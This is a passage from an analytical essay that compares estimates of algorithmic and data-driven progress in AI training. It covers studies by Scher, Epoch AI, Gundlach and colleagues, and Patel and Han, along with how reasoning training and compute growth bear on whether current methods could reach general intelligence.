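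Others think the present course may be enough. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* (early 2026) takes the faster growth of METR's time horizons since 2024 as a sign that AGI could be about three years away. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers the objection that AI would need millions of recorded examples of every job. It concludes that a data shortage would slow an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems speed up their own improvement, but wouldn't stop it.

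Neither argument shows that today's methods are sufficient. The extrapolation assumes that progress on METR's tasks, most of which involve software, will carry over to other work. Forethought's scenario relies on AI systems to find better methods.

### Measuring a better method

A better method lets a developer reach the same score with less compute. Suppose a new method needs 10 units of compute to reach a score that used to take 100. Its gain is a factor of 10, and a developer who spends all 100 units on it should do as well as one who spends 1,000 on the old method. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls this software progress, because better training data can have the same effect as a better algorithm. (Epoch AI is a research institute that tracks trends in AI.)

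Scher (2025), in *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, applied this idea to models from 2023 to 2025. He used the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For a score of 40 points, the calculation goes as follows:

1. List every model that scored at least 40, with its release date and estimated training compute. There were 22.
2. Keep only the models that reached 40 with less compute than any before them. Six remain, released between January 20 and September 10, 2025.
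3. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of their compute over time. Along this line, the compute needed falls by a factor of about 6 in 233 days.
4. Convert this to a yearly rate:

$$6^{365/233} \approx 16.6$$

So the compute needed for 40 points was falling about 17-fold a year. But converting a few months' change to a yearly rate magnifies any error. The same method gives almost 30,000-fold for a score of 45 and only about twofold for a score of 50, where the line runs through just two models released five weeks apart. In an even more extreme example from Epoch AI, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and reached similar performance with roughly a fifth of the training compute. If that happened every month, the yearly gain would be $5^{12}$, or about 244 million-fold.

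Scher's median across all the score levels is 16-fold a year, and his average, which gives more weight to the levels he trusts most, is 57-fold. A critic suspected that this average depended on two models that used unusually large amounts of compute for their performance. When Scher removed them, the average fell to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold.

### Why the estimates differ

Other studies give much lower figures. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated a threefold gain per year from 2012 to 2023. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* notes that this is close to a guess of about fourfold by Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, and to a threefold estimate based on the falling price of running open models. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated sixfold. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues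 (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, and Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models from scratch and found smaller gains.

| Study | Gain per year | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | 1.6-fold | Small models trained with the methods and data of 2019 and of 2025 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1-fold | Methods of 2012 and 2023, extrapolated from small models to large ones |
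| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3-fold | Published language models, initial training only |
| Ho and colleagues | 6-fold | The most capable models across 38 benchmarks |
| Scher | 16-fold or 57-fold | The cheapest models to reach a given score |

Much of the difference arises because Scher measures how quickly developers can match a score that someone has already reached. One way they can do this is distillation, which trains a small model on a large model's answers. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's ability with about 3% of the training compute. That 3% excludes the compute used to train the larger model, so part of the apparent improvement in methods may come from compute that isn't counted for the small model.

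The period Scher studied also includes reasoning models, which use more compute for each answer. Estimates of training compute leave out this extra compute too. Recent models may also have been trained on more material that resembles the benchmarks.

The study behind the threefold figure assumed that every developer had equally good methods at any given time. An Epoch AI article reports the researcher Parker Whitfill's argument that correcting this assumption could make the estimated growth rate as much as nine times slower. The article's author, who worked on both the threefold and sixfold estimates, now guesses tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold.

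### Splitting a year's progress

Ho and colleagues came closest to measuring how much of each year's progress came from compute and how much from better methods. They first put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale. A model's predicted score on a benchmark is

$$\sigma\big(\alpha\,(C - D)\big)$$

Here $C$ is the model's capability, $D$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $\alpha$ sets how quickly scores rise with capability. The function $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, so a model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Models tested on different benchmarks can share the scale if enough other models' scores link those benchmarks. Epoch AI uses the same approach to produce its regularly updated Epoch Capabilities Index. The index doesn't test executive function, but models that rank higher on the scale also tend to have longer METR time horizons.

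The researchers then related capability to training compute $F$:

$$C = k \ln F + b$$

Here $k$ is the return on extra compute, and $b$ is the quality of the methods and data. The estimate of $k$ comes from families of Meta's Llama models, whose members differ in size but share a training recipe. With $k = 0.168$, $b$ rose by 0.297 a year among leading models. To gain as much from compute alone, a developer would have had to multiply its compute by $e^{0.297/0.168}$, or about six, each year.

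The leading models' capability rose by about 0.55 a year. On these figures, better methods and data contributed about 0.30 of that and extra compute about 0.25. The split is very uncertain, because each Llama family gave a different value of $k$. Methods and data could have contributed anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5 a year.

The equation also assumes that a better method multiplies the value of compute by the same factor in a small model as in a large one. Gundlach and colleagues have evidence that this is wrong.

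### Methods that pay off at scale

Gundlach and colleagues compared the transformer with the LSTM, an older network that reads a text in order and keeps a running summary. They also removed later improvements to the transformer to measure the effect of each. Most of these improvements saved less than half the compute. In a small model, all the tested changes together, including the move from LSTM to transformer, made training 7.9 times more efficient. Multiplying their separate gains would have predicted 21.7 times, so multiplying published improvements exaggerates progress.

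The advantage of the transformer over the LSTM grew with scale. When the researchers required more accurate predictions of text, which takes a larger training run, it rose from about 8-fold to 29-fold. They extrapolated this trend to the compute budgets of 2023 and combined it with other estimates:

| Change | Gain at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| From LSTM to early transformer | 352-fold |
| Better division of compute between model size and training data | 3.7-fold |
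| All other changes studied | 2.6-fold |
| Total | about 3,360-fold |

Gains multiply, so their logarithms show how much each contributed. The first two changes make up

$$\frac{\ln 352 + \ln 3.7}{\ln 3360} \approx 88\%$$

of the total. The value of both depends on scale.

This makes the measured rate of progress depend on the baseline. Suppose a developer uses one modern transformer design for six years and increases only its compute, at the historical rate. The design's efficiency advantage over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year, or nineteenfold over the six years. A study that used the LSTM as its baseline would therefore report rapid algorithmic progress, even though the design never changed. The design stays about twice as efficient as a plain transformer, so a study with that baseline would find no progress.

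The contributions of ideas and hardware therefore don't simply add up, so the improvement can't be divided into a share for each. The extra compute would have achieved much less without the transformer, which would itself have been a modest improvement without the extra compute.

A method of this kind is also hard to recognise with little compute. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* notes that some compute-dependent improvements did almost nothing for small models or even made them worse. Conversely, Alex Paino, who worked on the initial training of GPT-4.5, has said that many innovations look good at small scale and then disappoint at large scale. Researchers therefore need a lot of compute to find out which ideas are good.

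The 88% figure is an extrapolation. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, while DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion, and the study covers nothing after 2023. The two changes still accounted for most of the total when the researchers raised or lowered the difference in scaling between the two designs by 25%. But *Algorithmic progress in language models* attributed only about a fifth of the gains to the transformer, compared with 72% in this study. It noted that its estimate might be too low if the transformer also made larger amounts of compute useful.

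### Better data

Patel and Han tested how much of the progress came from data. They trained small models using combinations of seven published training recipes and seven text collections, all from 2019 to 2025. The oldest collection contained web pages that Reddit users had linked to and rated highly. The newest came from a much larger part of the web, and its makers had trained a program to predict which pages would improve a model.

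At the largest scale tested, the better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, and the better recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The combined gain was again smaller than the product of the two, which is about 44. The reported combined gain of 1.57-fold per year implies about 15-fold over six years.

Patel and Han don't conclude that work on models mattered little. Much of that work kept large training runs from failing or becoming impractically slow, a benefit that barely shows in small models that would have trained successfully anyway. Careful data selection may also matter less for large models, which have more capacity to learn from mediocre text.

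Much of what researchers have called algorithmic progress may be better filtering of web pages, which isn't the kind of conceptual advance that would make goal-directed behaviour more general. Epoch AI also thinks that data explains much of the progress, though it doubts that data and scale together fully account for the fastest estimated rates of progress.

### Reasoning training as a test case

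Reasoning training is a more recent test. Developers once used about a hundred times as much compute for pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, as for all later training. From about September 2024, reinforcement learning on written reasoning made later training much more productive. This change probably explains much of the improvement from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 in Corrêa's planning tests.

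Progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index sped up in the same year, from about 8 points per year before April 2024 to 15 afterwards, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found strong evidence of faster progress in three of the four measures it examined and attributed the acceleration to reasoning models.

The change came about five months before OpenAI released the first such model, so the dates don't match exactly. Ho and colleagues also found that their statistical test for a change in trend falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time when they ran it on artificial data with a steady trend.

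A comparison between kinds of model is more convincing. According to Epoch AI, the leading score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for models without reasoning training. This gap may still exaggerate the effect of reasoning training, since developers presumably put less effort into models they no longer considered their best.

#### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

Two models that OpenAI released in 2025 come close to a natural experiment. GPT-4.5, released in February, was a very large model with little reasoning training. GPT-5, released in August, performed better on many tasks, including coding. Yet Epoch AI estimates in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) that GPT-5 was the first GPT model to use less training compute than its predecessor.

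Epoch AI illustrates the saving with round figures. Suppose GPT-4.5 cost $200 million in pre-training and $2 million in later training. With the new techniques, a model with only $20 million of pre-training could do equally well with the same $2 million of later training, reducing the total from $202 million to $22 million. These figures do not come from OpenAI's accounts, and Epoch AI stresses that the tenfold saving in pre-training is rough and depends on the benchmark.

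*Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* used Llama models to predict how a model with ten times GPT-4's pre-training compute should perform. GPT-4.5 did at least that well, so scaling had not failed, but more pre-training was an expensive way to improve. In the news site Transformer's article *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI says he believes OpenAI was dismayed to find GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic.

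Reasoning training therefore passes the equal-compute test proposed earlier if only training compute counts. It is less clear that it passes if compute at the time of use counts too. GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-5 scores 2.65 on the capability scale that Ho and colleagues built, but the GPT-5 score is for high reasoning effort, which uses much more compute per answer.

### The compute behind a new method

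The final training run is only part of the cost of a model. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that OpenAI's spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. GPT-5 may therefore have taken more compute to develop than GPT-4.5, even though its final training run took less. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs or answering users.

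Reasoning training was also cheap only at first. By one estimate that Epoch AI cites, developers can increase its compute tenfold every four months. In the example above, the $2 million would become $20 million after four months, equal to the cost of pre-training, and $200 million after eight. From then on, any further increase in reasoning training would raise the total budget by nearly the same proportion. In September 2025, Epoch AI expected this pace to last little more than a year and predicted that GPT-6 would probably need more training compute than GPT-4.5.

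The method also depended on earlier scaling. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce successful attempts, so a model has to succeed occasionally before it can improve. Epoch AI thinks reasoning training would probably have done little for GPT-2, a small model from 2019, even if someone had thought of it then.

These findings are relevant to whether AI systems could soon take over the search for better methods. In the models that economists and forecasters use, progress accelerates by itself if doubling the total research effort more than doubles the efficiency of training. Estimates fall on both sides of this threshold, but they include gains that may have come from scaling up a few old ideas rather than from research. If so, a million automated researchers with a fixed supply of chips would achieve less than the estimates suggest. Epoch AI's author now considers self-accelerating progress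 less likely than before, though still possible. Improvements in data might be easier to automate, because a program can train small models on different selections of text and compare the results.

### What chips, power and networks supply

Compute is still growing quickly. Gundlach and colleagues cite about fourfold annual growth in the compute used to train notable models. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that OpenAI's Stargate data centres had 0.3 gigawatts of power in operation in April 2026 and should exceed 9 gigawatts by 2029, a thirtyfold increase.

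The equation from Ho and colleagues gives a rough idea of what thirty times as much training compute would be worth with unchanged methods:

$$0.168 \times \ln 30 \approx 0.57$$

This is about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, or one year of progress at the recent rate. It would be a large improvement, but developers achieved as much in 2025 by training a model differently. The calculation is only a guide, because power isn't the same as training compute and Gundlach's results suggest that the return on compute may change with new methods.

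Faster chips shorten each experiment, and more power lets a developer run more experiments at once. Better networks allow a single training run to use more chips than one site can hold. According to the notes *GPT 4.5*, OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, said that the company had to train GPT-4.5 across several clusters. He said the next tenfold increase would require fault tolerance, the ability of a run to continue when some of its machines fail.

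More trials can make the difference between learning a skill and not learning it. Suppose a model completes a certain billing repair once in a million attempts on average. The chance that training includes even one success is 0.1% with a thousand attempts and 63% with a million. More hardware could therefore produce a new ability without any change to the method.

A million attempts at repairing billing software require a million copies of a realistic billing system and a way to tell which attempts succeeded. The job also needs a clear objective and a lasting memory. Chips can run all of this, but they don't supply it. A capable model could write practice tasks and check answers, so people may not always have to design everything, but the checks would still have to reflect what the company wants.

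### Which version of the claim holds up

The claim that hardware doesn't produce general intelligence is false if it means that compute contributes nothing to general abilities. GPT-4.5 improved on GPT-4 about as much as expected from its extra compute, and much of the transformer's advantage comes from scale. The claim is true, but not very controversial, if it means that faster machines don't make an unsuitable program general. STRIPS would still undo its own work on a modern chip, and even Sutton calls for better general methods.

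Reasoning training offers some support for the claim that today's methods won't reach AGI however much compute developers give them. This change of method in 2024 brought gains that would have required about ten times as much compute through pre-training alone. But the gains don't show that pre-training had reached a limit, and the new method used a well-known technique that became productive partly because models had grown. The next improvement might be another change of that size, or it might require something much less familiar, such as a way for a model to keep learning during use.

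A direct test would hold the method and data fixed, increase compute at least a hundredfold, and check whether particular weaknesses disappear. It could include Ye's failing tools without the added instruction, and research questions like those the agents failed on in the study by Kirgis and colleagues. If the larger model still needed the same help from people, that would be good evidence of a missing idea. Only a few companies could afford the experiment, and they have little commercial reason to spend so much while leaving the method unchanged.
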